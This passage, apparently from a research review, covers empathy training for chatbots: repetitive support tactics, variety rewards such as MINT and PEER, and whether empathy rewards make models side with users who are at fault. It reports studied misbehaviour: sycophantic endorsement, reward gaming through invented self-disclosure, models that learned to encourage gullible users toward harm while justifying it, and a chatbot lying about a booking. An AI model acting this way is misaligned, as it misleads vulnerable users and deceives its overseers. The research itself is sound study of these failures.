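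## Why do replies repeat themselves, and can a reward for variety help?

A person might leave a conversation because the supporter keeps doing the same thing. Suppose a model validates the feelings of the woman who failed her driving test, restates her problem, suggests writing to her employer and explains how rebooking works. She answers that she is too ashamed to write. The next reply repeats the same four steps in new words, handling her shame exactly as the previous reply handled the failed test.

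### Repetition from one turn to the next

Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, measured this kind of repetition. They used the ten tactics Gueorguieva and colleagues had defined for single replies: advice, information, offers of help, questions, paraphrase, validation, reappraisal (another way to see the situation), empowerment (praise for the person's strengths), emotional expression ("I'm so sorry to hear that") and self-disclosure.

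To label thousands of replies, the researchers trained a tagger on 3,164 sentences that an annotator with a doctoral background in psychology had marked by hand. For each sentence, the tagger predicts whether each tactic is present. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed tactics and false alarms, was 0.80 out of 1. It was best at spotting questions (0.94) and worst at spotting reappraisal (0.59), which has few telltale words.

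Tactic stickiness is the probability that a tactic used in one turn appears again in the supporter's next turn. If a reply uses four tactics and the next reply repeats two of them, the stickiness for that pair is 0.5. The table compares the stickiness of three chatbots and human supporters.

| Supporter | Tactic stickiness | Shared word pairs | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.87 |
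| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Llama 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.86 |

The chatbots repeated tactics about twice as often as the humans. They also reused more wording, but the two groups did not differ on a standard measure of similarity in meaning. The chatbots gave advice in 64–89% of their turns and information in 63–80%, and the tactics they used most were also the ones they repeated most. They asked questions in 25–34% of turns, compared with 42% for the humans.

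Length explains part of the gap in stickiness. The human supporters averaged 21 words and two tactics per turn. Someone who picked two of the ten tactics at random each turn would repeat 20% of them, while someone who picked five would repeat 50%. Zhan and colleagues also checked how often a tactic appeared when the previous turn had not used it. The previous turn made little difference for the humans but a large one for the chatbots, so length can't be the whole explanation.

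The humans and chatbots were also talking to different people. The chatbot conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT logs, and SENSE-7, a set of supportive conversations that users rated. Some of the chatbots' repetition may be appropriate, since a user who asks for advice more than once should probably get it each time.

Across 69 of the SENSE-7 conversations, users were less willing to use the chatbot again the more it repeated its tactics. The correlation was −0.29, so this repetition, or stickiness, accounts for about 8% of the variation in willingness. The evidence is weak because Zhan and colleagues compared stickiness with four user ratings, and only this result was statistically significant (p = 0.017). It would narrowly miss the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that is usual for four tests. A chatbot may also repeat itself more in conversations that are already going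 badly.

### Do newer models repeat themselves too?

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023 or earlier, and the evidence on later models is less direct. *HEART* (2026), a test led by the healthcare company Hippocratic AI, gave people and 16 models the same 300 unfinished supportive conversations to continue. The models included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Across 15 support strategies, the gap between the most and least used was 60 percentage points for humans and 71–80 points for the four model families. The models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement.

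In twenty of the *HEART* conversations, the seeker was angry, sceptical or resistant. Human responders were more likely to name the tension or set a boundary, while the models tended to repeat the reassurance and problem-solving that had worked elsewhere. Leading models that beat the average human on ordinary conversations only matched the average human on these. So the models of 2025 still relied on a few strategies. But each model wrote only one reply per conversation, so *HEART* doesn't measure how often a model repeats its own tactics.

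Empathy training doesn't reliably widen the range of tactics a model uses. Huang and colleagues used the ten tactics to classify replies from policies trained with the methods described earlier. The MICA policy mostly paraphrased what the seeker said, whatever the seeker's emotion. The RLVER policy used more tactics, particularly advice, validation and offers of help, and varied them more with the emotion. Adding CARE's rubrics to either method widened the range further.

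### A reward for changing tactics

Zhan and colleagues developed MINT (multi-turn inter-tactic novelty training) to reduce this repetition. For each point in a conversation, the policy writes eight replies. The scorer trained on PsychoCounsel-Preference rates their quality, and the tagger labels their tactics. GRPO then uses this reward:

reward = length factor × (quality + divergence).

The length factor is 1 for replies of up to 200 tokens and shrinks for longer ones. A further penalty applies to replies that name their own tactics.

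Divergence measures how far the reply's mix of tactics has moved from the mix in the supporter's last turn. It is the KL divergence, the same kind of quantity as the penalty that keeps a policy near its starting point, except that here a larger value earns more reward:

divergence = sum over the ten tactics of [new share × ln(new share / old share)].

If a tactic was missing from the previous turn, its old share would be zero, and the formula would divide by zero. MINT therefore adds 0.1 to every tactic's count before calculating the shares. It also caps the divergence at 5.

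Suppose the last turn to the woman with the driving test contained two sentences of advice and two of information, and the new reply contains two questions and two sentences of validation. Adding 0.1 to the count for each of the 10 tactics raises the total for each reply from 4 to 5. A tactic with two sentences then has a share of 2.1 / 5 = 0.42, and an unused tactic has 0.1 / 5 = 0.02.

| Tactic | Old share | New share | Contribution |
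|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 0.42 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Information | 0.42 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| Questions | 0.02 | 0.42 | 1.28 |
| Validation | 0.02 | 0.42 | 1.28 |
| Each of the other six | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |

The divergence is about 2.44. It would be 0 if the reply repeated two sentences of advice and two of information, and 0.77 if it had one sentence each of advice, information, questions and validation.

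MINT rescales quality and divergence before adding them, so that the lowest of the eight replies gets 0 on each measure and the highest gets 1. This can make variety outweigh quality. If the best reply keeps the last turn's mix of tactics, it may get 1 + 0 = 1. A reply with a quality score halfway between the best and the worst, and the biggest change of tactics, gets 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. The woman may have just answered a question and need a follow-up, but a reply that moved on to something else would get a higher reward.

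The comparison also goes back only one turn. A policy that alternated between advice plus information in one reply and questions plus validation in the next would earn 2.44 every time and have zero stickiness, although the woman would soon notice the pattern.

### What MINT changed

Zhan and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on the chatbot conversations in which they had measured repetition. They tested the trained models at 315 points in the 50 conversations with human supporters. A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, rated the replies for validation, encouragement to say more and understanding, and for three faults: unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing emotions. Its ratings agreed with the experts' middle rating about as well as the two most similar experts agreed with each other.

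The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with the six ratings combined into one empathy score from 1 to 5.

| Replies | Empathy | Tactics per reply | Stickiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 2.90 | 1.97 | 0.27 |
| Untrained, plain prompt | 3.75 | 4.65 | 0.57 |
| Untrained, prompt lists earlier tactics | 3.78 | 4.54 | 0.40 |
| Trained on quality only | 4.62 | 6.58 | 0.67 |
| Quality and varied word choice | 4.58 | 5.57 | 0.57 |
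| Quality and divergence (MINT) | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.42 |
| Quality and breadth | 3.49 | 8.83 | 0.86 |
| Quality, divergence and breadth | 4.08 | 7.73 | 0.72 |

MINT raised empathy by 25.3% on average across the two models and cut stickiness by 26.3% on the 4B model. On the 1.7B model, stickiness was 0.51 both before and after training.

Most of the gain in empathy came from the quality score, as training on quality alone raised it by about 23%. The divergence term added only about two percentage points, but it had more effect on the style of the replies. On the 4B model, the rating for unsolicited advice fell from 2.01 to 1.73 with quality training and to 1.11 with MINT. The rating for understanding rose from 3.20 to 4.05 with quality training and to 4.30 with MINT. Validation was lower with MINT (4.11) than with quality training (4.58), as one would expect from a reward for variety.

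Prompting reduced repetition just as well without any training. Stickiness fell to 0.40 on both models when the prompt listed the tactics used in earlier turns and asked for different ones. Empathy barely improved on the 4B model, but Zhan and colleagues didn't try this prompt with the policy trained on quality. Combining the two might match MINT with less compute.

Rewarding breadth, meaning how many different tactics a reply uses and how evenly it uses them, worked badly. The 4B policy learned to put nearly nine of the ten tactics into each reply, and its rating for turning the conversation to itself rose from 1.08 to 4.23. Self-disclosure is one of the ten tactics, so a policy can increase its reward by claiming experiences that a language model can't have had. Rewarding varied word choice left stickiness at the same level as in the untrained model.

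The stickiness column closely follows the number of tactics per reply. In most rows, stickiness is about a tenth of that number, as it would be if the tactics were chosen at random. Much of the difference in stickiness between MINT and quality training therefore comes from MINT's replies having fewer tactics. The comparison with the untrained 4B model is less affected by this, since both used about 4.7 tactics per reply and MINT's replies still overlapped less with the previous turn.

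That previous turn came from the human supporter in a recorded conversation, not from the model. Zhan and colleagues gave each policy the supporter's earlier replies because the seeker's recorded messages would no longer make sense after different ones. In their worked examples, stickiness counts the tactics that the policy's reply shares with the supporter's last turn. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a MINT policy would stop repeating itself over a whole conversation.

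Low stickiness does not always come with a high empathy score. The human supporters repeated tactics least but received the lowest empathy score of any group in the table. In one of the published conversations, the human supporter asks a question in five consecutive turns. Some of those questions are useful, such as whether problems at home are adding to the strain of a new job.

### Varied tactics, familiar replies

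Three published replies by the 4B MINT policy show a kind of repetition that stickiness does not capture. One seeker is burnt out after a promotion, another is thinking about therapy for the first time, and a third has just lost a job and worries about being too old to get another. All three replies open with "It sounds like you're", praise the seeker's courage or strength, and end by asking about a small or first step.

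Each reply changes tactics from the human's last turn, but MINT never compares replies to different people, so its reward doesn't discourage giving everyone much the same reply. Gueorguieva and colleagues worry that people who get used to the models' template could come to expect it from one another.

The seeker considering therapy had just thanked the supporter and seemed ready to end the conversation. The human supporter offered to come over, watch television and drink wine, a reply that scored 2.83. MINT's reply, which scored a perfect 5.00, asked what stood out most about seeking help, what felt most hopeful and what the next small step might be. Some people would welcome those questions, but someone trying to say goodbye might not. The quality score and the divergence term also don't measure whether a reply endorses the seeker's account, so greater variety doesn't prevent replies from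 endorsing it.

### How training narrows what a model writes

Reinforcement learning itself can also reduce a policy's variety. Suppose a question and a sympathetic observation would help the woman equally, but the scorer gives them 0.80 and 0.79. A policy then gets the highest average reward by always asking the question. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes this kind of narrowing even when several answers are valid. Researchers call the loss of randomness in a policy's choices entropy collapse. The counselling policy that came to open most replies with "Okay" may be an example.

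But most of the variety may disappear in training stages other than reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how each stage changed this variety, as a percentage of the model's variety before the first of these stages.

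| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation (SFT) | Preference training (DPO) | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to reason first | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Trained to answer directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Imitation caused most of the loss of variety, especially when the examples came from only two teacher models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that imitation can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. Most empathy training starts from a model that has already been through these training stages, so its replies may be alike before the empathy reward has any effect.

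A model's writing can also become more varied in wording but less varied in meaning. In Olmo 3's stories, variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in the version trained to reason first, while variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reward for unusual words could therefore leave a model that offers support making the same point in many different ways.

Karouzos and colleagues' results may not fully apply to empathy. None of their tasks was emotional support, and most of the rewards came from answers that a program could check. A scorer that slightly overrates one style of sympathy could reduce the variety of a model's replies more than a reward based on such checks.

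### PEER and the cost of being redundant

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *COMPEER*, saw replies become more repetitive late in their own empathy training. They renamed the method PEER in a later revision. Its policy reasons in three steps before it replies:

1. It identifies the seeker's main problem and whether the conversation is at the stage of exploration, comforting or action.
2. It infers the seeker's emotion and how strong it is, using an image of the seeker's face where the data include one.
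3. It chooses one of eight support strategies.

The reward covers both the reasoning and the reply. It comes from UnifiReward, a scorer trained on examples in which annotators marked each reasoning step as right or wrong and compared the model's reply with the original one. UnifiReward scores the steps in order and then the reply, so it can detect when the reasoning supports offering comfort but the reply gives advice.

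In the revised version, each correct step earns 0.5 points, a good reply earns 0.5 and a complete format earns 1, so the reply accounts for only a sixth of the maximum score. In the original tests, the scorer's best version matched the annotators' verdict on the reply only 61% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4o, and caught only 36% of the mistakes about emotion.

To keep replies varied, PEER reduces the reward for redundant ones:

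new reward = reward / [(1 + τ × similarity to the other replies) × (1 + τ × similarity to the conversation so far)].

The other replies are those the policy wrote to the same message. The factor τ is close to 1 unless replies are only a few tokens long, when it is close to 0 so that greetings and goodbyes aren't penalised.

Suppose a reply to the woman scores 3 points but has similarities of 0.8 to the other replies and 0.6 to the conversation. With τ at 1, its reward falls to 3 / (1.8 × 1.6), or 1.04. A reply that scores 2.5 points with similarities of 0.4 and 0.3 gets a higher reward, 2.5 / (1.4 × 1.3), or 1.37, so training favors it.

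Because the conversation so far includes the seeker's messages, a reply may lose reward under this formula for mentioning the woman's own details, such as the March date. The original version also deducted a point for each mistake, so rewards could be negative. Redundancy then reduced the penalty for a bad reply, because a redundant reply's reward was divided by a larger number. For example, −3 divided by 2.88 is −1.04, while −3 divided by 1.82 is −1.65.

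PEER's developers tested it on ESC-Eval, where a simulated seeker talks to the model and language models grade the conversation. The table shows the variety grades, out of 100. The original experiments started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the revised ones from Qwen3-VL.

| Training | Original version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5 | 77.4 |
| Imitation | 76.0 | 62.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 64.9 | 67.9 |
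| Reinforcement learning, redundancy penalised | 76.9 | 78.5 |

The two versions give different causes for the repetition. In the original, variety fell when reinforcement learning replaced imitation. In the revision, imitation had the lowest grade for variety, and reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss. The revision fits the results for Olmo 3 better. In both versions, penalising redundancy raised variety slightly above the untrained model's level.

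Scores for support on the Sentient Benchmark were also higher with the penalty, rising from 36.2 to 48.9 in the original version and from 73.5 to 85.1 in the revision. But Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording replies share, barely changed in the revision, so the graders saw more variety than it detected.

A more varied policy can still produce a generic reply. In PEER's published example, a seeker feels lost in a new world, misses simpler times and wishes for a way to adapt. PEER's reply says that feeling overwhelmed by change is understandable and proposes talking about a routine. Wang and colleagues present it as more attuned than the untrained model's long, poetic reply. It is easier to read, but it moves from validation to advice in two sentences and includes no question about what has changed.

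## Does the training make models side with people who are in the wrong?

A reply can be warm and attentive and still mislead someone about their own conduct. Suppose the woman who failed her driving test came home and shouted at her sister, who had only asked how it went. She tells the model that her sister should have known better than to ask. The model could reply that anyone would be upset after a third failure, and that her sister probably deserves an apology. It could instead agree that her sister was thoughtless, which might please her more that evening.

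Even without empathy training, language models endorse some users' accounts of events, as GPT-5.6 did in a minority of its replies to Reddit posts. A reward based on how the person seeking support feels could make this more common.

### Training on people who want to hear they are right

RLVER, the method by Wang and colleagues, trains a model with rewards based on the moods of simulated seekers. Some of these seekers secretly want to hear that they did nothing wrong, but the model isn't given this information. It might learn to recognise these seekers and endorse only them, or it might endorse everyone more readily.

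Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, tested which of these happens. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on RLVER's 500 characters, setting the share who privately wanted validation to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%. RLVER's own share is 24.6%, which apparently combines the 66 characters who want agreement that they were not at fault with the 57 who want sincere praise. Qwen3.6, a newer open model, played the characters.

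The researchers then tested the policies on 1,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had found half of the writers at fault. Each policy wrote one reply to each post, and two judge models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma-4, labelled the replies. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the writer they were not in the wrong and named no fault of theirs, so a sympathetic reply that also pointed out a fault should not count. Two people labelled 150 of the replies, and when the two people agreed, the judges matched them at least 96% of the time.

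The untrained model endorsed 34% of the at-fault writers. After training without any validation-seeking characters, it endorsed 34–36%. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of validation-seeking characters raised the endorsement rate by 3.1 points as measured by Qwen3.6 and by 4.4 points as measured by Gemma-4.

Asking for honesty did not measurably reduce the training's effect. In one version of the test, the writer added a request such as "if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". Across the six runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault writers rose by 11 points with this request and by 13 points without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The request also had little effect on the untrained model.

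The table shows the increase for writers who were at fault and asked for honesty, in the four Qwen2.5 runs that the researchers chose in advance as their main test.

| Share of validation-seekers | Increase, Qwen3.6 judge | Increase, Gemma-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| 24.6%, first run | 13.4 points | 16.6 points |
| 24.6%, second run | 6.4 points | 7.4 points |
| 50%, first run | 10.6 points | 13.0 points |
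| 50%, second run | 20.9 points | 25.2 points |

Endorsement rose in every run, but it rose more in one run with 24.6% validation-seekers than in one with 50%. The share therefore predicts the average effect much better than it predicts the result of a single run.

### A lower bar with the same discrimination

The policy might be endorsing more at-fault writers either because it has become worse at telling who is at fault or because it now endorses people on weaker grounds. Zhang and colleagues distinguished between these explanations using signal detection theory, a way of analysing decisions based on uncertain evidence.

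Imagine that the model gives every writer a score for how blameless they seem and endorses everyone above a certain bar. Blameless writers score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the height of the bar. They are calculated as

d′ = z(share of blameless writers endorsed) − z(share of at-fault writers endorsed)

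c = −½ × [z(share of blameless writers endorsed) + z(share of at-fault writers endorsed)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, positive for higher percentages and negative for lower ones.

The untrained model sided with 61% of blameless writers and 34% of at-fault ones. Suppose training raises these figures to 76% and 50%. The second pair is invented, but it is close to the experiment's results at the highest share of validation-seekers.

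| | Blameless endorsed | At-fault endorsed | Discrimination (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| After training | 76% | 50% | 0.71 | −0.35 |

The model's discrimination between blameless and at-fault writers stays near 0.7, while its bar for endorsing a writer drops by 0.42. A count of correct verdicts would not show this drop. If endorsing a blameless writer and declining to endorse an at-fault one both count as correct, the model is right about 63.5% of the posts before training and 63% after it.

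The real results followed this pattern. Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0 to 50% lowered the criterion by 0.46 as measured with Qwen3.6 and by 0.69 with Gemma-4. Discrimination didn't fall and may have risen slightly.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a remedy should restore a higher threshold for siding with users, since the ability to distinguish users who are in the wrong from those who are not is intact. But that ability was weak to begin with. With d′ at 0.7, the two groups overlap heavily, so a threshold high enough to stop most wrongful endorsements would also deny support to many people who had done nothing wrong.

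### Why everyone gets the endorsement

A policy that can't tell what each person wants will do best by choosing whatever earns the most reward on average. Suppose that endorsing a validation-seeker raises the final mood score by 20 points, while endorsing anyone else lowers it by 5. These numbers are invented. If a quarter of the characters seek validation, always endorsing changes the average score by

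0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 5 = +1.25,

so training favours it. If only 12% do, the change is 2.4 − 4.4 = −2, and training discourages it. Real conversations differ in how much endorsement gains or costs, so the actual change is gradual.

The training conversations fit this explanation. The characters' opening messages gave only weak clues about their goals. Some characters wanted to reflect on or analyse what had happened, not to be endorsed, but the share of them the policy endorsed rose from 71% to 92% during training. The policy also rarely challenged anyone in the sets of four conversations that GRPO compared, so there was seldom a candid one to reinforce.

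Policies trained with more validation-seekers also moved further from the original model, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether that distance explained the change in behaviour. Among policies that had moved equally far, the share of validation-seekers still mattered, and distance alone had almost no effect. Results were similar when the requests were reworded. With a third judge model, GLM-4-9B, the increase was smaller, at 1.1 points for each 10-point rise in the share of validation-seekers.

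The effect doesn't require the emotion score either. In another set of runs, the reward was a judge's general rating of the whole conversation, made without seeing the character's goal or the emotion score. For at-fault writers who asked for honesty, the gap in endorsement between the 0% and 50% runs was 13 points, compared with 17 when the reward was the emotion score. The judge could read the character's reactions, which sound pleased when the character gets the validation it wants. Replacing a seeker's reported feelings with an outside judge's rating may therefore leave much of the problem in place if the judge reads the seeker's answers.

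A version of the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B gave a larger increase, 18–22 points, with a 50% share of validation-seekers. One Llama run with no validation-seekers also rose by 6 points, so part of that increase has another cause.

### When the policy can tell who wants validation

Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with each character's goal included in either the system prompt or the character's first message. These policies endorsed at least 96% of writers whose stated goal was to seek validation, whether or not the writers were at fault. When at-fault writers stated a different goal, the policies endorsed them less often than the untrained model did.

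This protects some people but leaves others worse off, and it doesn't make the model's endorsement depend any more on who is at fault. It also relies on users saying what they want, which most don't do.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already found a more dangerous form of targeting. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone. Most gave good ratings to sound advice, but a minority, whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged them to go ahead.

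Even when only 2% of users were gullible, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could tell them apart because the conversation included a description of each user. It also targeted gullible users when the descriptions did not state outright that they were gullible, so a model may be able to identify such users from fairly indirect signs.

Williams and colleagues trained the models with KTO, which learns from good and bad ratings of individual replies, rather than with PPO or GRPO. They argue that the result arises because people can give feedback for bad reasons, and that a stronger training method would exploit such feedback more effectively. They saw the same kind of harm in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

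The models' written reasoning usually justified the harmful advice as good for the user. RLVER's thinking version would let people read the model's reasoning before it replies, but such justifications make harmful advice harder to catch that way.

Williams and colleagues wrote some of the simulated users to reward harmful replies, so the experiment can't show how many real people would do so. It does show that the number needn't be large for the problem to arise. The risk may also grow as chatbots store memories about their users, which could help a model identify those who reward agreement.

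### Models that researchers have already released

To see whether the problem extends beyond their own training runs, Zhang and colleagues compared seven publicly released empathy models with their base models. One, RLVER's GRPO version with thinking, cut off too many replies to be usable. Both judges found that five of the other six endorsed writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty more often than their base models did.

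The researchers had predicted that RLVER's GRPO version without thinking and the 4-billion-parameter MINT model would show the effect. The RLVER model showed an increase of 3.1 points according to one judge and 5.6 according to the other, but the MINT model changed by −0.4 and +2.6 points respectively, so the prediction failed. The difference might be because MINT's reward came from scoring single replies rather than from a seeker's reactions, but the smaller MINT model did show an increase.

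Kardia-R1's endorsement rate rose from 30% to 64%, according to Qwen3.6. Its reward wasn't based on a seeker's reactions, so simulated users who secretly want validation can't be the direct cause. The imitation stage, which produced most of its gain in empathy, may have contributed. Each released model differs from its base model in several ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the cause of the change.

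Developers relying on the usual tests would have missed the problem. On EQ-Bench 3, the policies that Zhang and colleagues trained scored between 48 and 58, compared with 50.3 for the untrained model, and the scores were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers. A standard test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, barely detected the change in the Qwen policies. *ELEPHANT*'s measure of validation didn't rise, because it also counts warm replies that name the writer's fault.

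The main score in the audit by S K and colleagues reflects how the simulated user feels. The audit didn't test whether the policy endorsed people who were at fault, so RLVER's good results in it don't contradict the finding about a lower bar.

The evidence for that finding is strong, but only within a narrow setting. Zhang and colleagues changed the share of validation-seekers directly and repeated most of the runs, but they used mainly one small model and one simulator, and tested only first replies to Reddit posts. A Reddit verdict is the majority opinion of readers who have heard one side of the story, so some writers they blamed may not have been at fault. This would make the measured difference between the two groups less clear, but it wouldn't explain why endorsement rose with the share of validation-seekers.

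### Warmth training without reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for this kind of harm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, solely to imitate the rewritten replies.

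The warmer models gave more wrong answers than the original models to questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The table shows the increases in error rate.

| What the user's message contained | Increase in errors |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 points |
| A mistaken belief and an expression of emotion | 12.1 points |

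Warmth did the most harm when users were sad or mistaken, and people who write to a model for support may well be both. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user who feels down says they think the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathises and agrees.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies. Those models made about as many errors as the originals, or fewer, so fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the warm models' additional errors. The warm models still did about as well as the originals on most tests of knowledge and mathematics, and refused harmful requests about as often. When the researchers used a system prompt to ask unmodified models to be warm, accuracy also tended to fall, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

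These experiments concern warmth as a training goal and don't show whether PPO or GRPO would make the problem better or worse. Most of the test questions also had a known answer, whereas sensible people may disagree about whether someone treated their sister badly. Ibrahim and colleagues report only early evidence that warm models are also too ready to affirm users who ask for personal advice.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

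On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people use, and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

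OpenAI's pre-release tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company released the model anyway and later called this the wrong decision. Its pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and it said it would add one.

This is the only one of these cases that involves real users' ratings, so it supports the concern that people sometimes reward a model for agreeing with them. But OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements that separate their effects, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and the update was not meant specifically as empathy training.

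### Can a model be both warm and honest?

A good friend can comfort the woman after her test and still tell her to apologise to her sister. GPT-5.6 came closer to doing both when it replied as a therapist.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can stay both warm and honest under pressure. In each of its 500 scenarios, a simulated user makes a case over five messages, often by repeating a request, appealing to feelings or pushing back. A judge model scores each conversation separately for sycophancy, such as abandoning a sound position because the user insists, and for how well the tested model acknowledges what the user has shared without exaggerating it or taking over the user's decisions.

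For example, suppose a team leader believes a colleague missed a deadline on purpose and wants to complain. A model that agrees because the leader is upset fails on sycophancy, and one that corrects the claim but ignores the leader's frustration fails on acknowledgement. A model can pass on both by acknowledging the frustration and explaining that a missed deadline doesn't prove intent.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models from 2026. Under a plain prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations designed to test for sycophancy, though seven nearly always acknowledged the user. The researchers then tried a prompt that put accuracy first, and a balanced prompt that also asked for warmth in proportion to what the user had shared. The table shows how often two of the models failed.

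| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash, sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash, acknowledgement | GPT-6-Astra, sycophancy | GPT-6-Astra, acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Balanced | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | 0.9% or less |

Putting accuracy first made both models far less sycophantic, but it also made them ignore or distort people's feelings more often. The balanced prompt removed most of the sycophancy without making them colder. It had similar effects on the other two models tested with it, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

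So warmth and honesty are largely compatible, although some conflict remains. On all four models, the accuracy prompt produced 5 to 18 points less sycophancy than the balanced one. The researchers also tuned the balanced prompt against the same rules the judge applied, so it probably scored better than it would elsewhere. The failure rates don't describe everyday use, because the scenarios were built to provoke failure.

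These results come from instructing existing models, and reinforcement learning could still increase the two qualities together. The runs without validation-seekers in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues are encouraging because endorsement stayed almost unchanged. But EQ-Bench 3 scores didn't clearly improve in those runs either, so they don't show that a policy can become much more supportive without lowering its standard for endorsement.

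FIGS also gives a reason to test whole conversations for endorsement. About 94% of the sycophantic failures that the judge cited came after the model's first reply. A model that first tells the woman to apologise might side with her when she insists that her sister started it, and a test of first replies would miss this.

### Possible remedies

Changing the mix of simulated users is the best-supported remedy so far. Removing all the users who wanted validation kept Qwen2.5-7B's rate of endorsing at-fault writers near its original level, though that was already a third. Removing them may also have a drawback, because some people who want to hear that they did nothing wrong really did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding simulated users who reward a supporter for challenging them, but nobody has yet tested whether this would help. They also recommend that developers report the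 mix they use.

Penalising endorsement directly has given unreliable results. Zhang and colleagues deducted reward when the policy endorsed characters who wanted reflection or debate. This lowered endorsement in one run and raised it in another. In a third run, it fell in conversations like those used in training but rose by 9.5 points for at-fault writers who asked for honesty. A penalty that applied only when the character was at fault removed endorsement in one run, reduced it in a second and failed in a third.

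Safety training and filters don't always prevent harmful behaviour. When Williams and colleagues mixed general safety examples into the training, harmful behaviour hardly fell, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. The model scored better on standard safety tests, though, which could give developers false confidence. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In a setting where the chatbot had learned to lie about having booked a ticket, the filter stopped the lies, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

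Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They have tested neither idea. Pulipaka and colleagues advise against using the two FIGS scores as a training reward, because a policy would learn to satisfy their judge's reading of the rules.

Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, propose a penalty for replies that mirror the user's emotions. They worry that constant validation will keep young people from learning to manage distress themselves. Their reward is

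reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, emotional similarity − 0.3),

where a sentiment model measures how closely the reply's emotional tone matches the user's message. A similarity of 0.8 would cost 0.05, and anything up to 0.3 would cost nothing. The formula is untested, including the values 0.1 and 0.3.

The penalty also seems to target the wrong behaviour. A sad, gentle reply that tells the woman to apologise could lose reward for matching her mood, while a cheerful reply that blames her sister could avoid the penalty. Soothing and endorsing were almost unrelated in GPT-5.6's replies, so penalising soothing can't be expected to reduce endorsement much.

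Jiao and colleagues also propose switching the model to a neutral style when the user is highly agitated, which is when NeMo's reward gives soothing the most weight. They acknowledge that such a model might respond insensitively to serious trauma or self-harm, and they call for a safety override in a crisis.

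## Do the gains hold with other judges, other tests and real people?

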